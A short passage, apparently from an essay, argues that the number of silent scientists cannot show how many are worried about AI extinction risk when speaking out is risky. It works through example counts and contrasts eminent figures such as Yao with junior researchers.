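Counting the silent scientists wouldn't show how many are worried either. If 500 of 1,000 scientists are worried and speaking is risky, 450 of the worried and 475 of the others might stay silent, a total of 925. If speaking is safe, the total could be the same with only about 45 worried scientists, with 18 of them and 907 of the other 955 staying silent. Wang, who attributes the quiet to control, and someone who attributes it to optimism could therefore see the same 925 silent scientists and disagree more than tenfold about how many are worried.

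Famous scientists can probably talk about extinction fairly safely, since Yao and others have done so repeatedly without any known penalty. The silence of an equally eminent colleague is therefore some evidence that the colleague is less worried. Asking China to slow down is riskier, especially since September 2026. Junior researchers have less protection than Yao on either subject, so their silence is very weak evidence of how worried they are.
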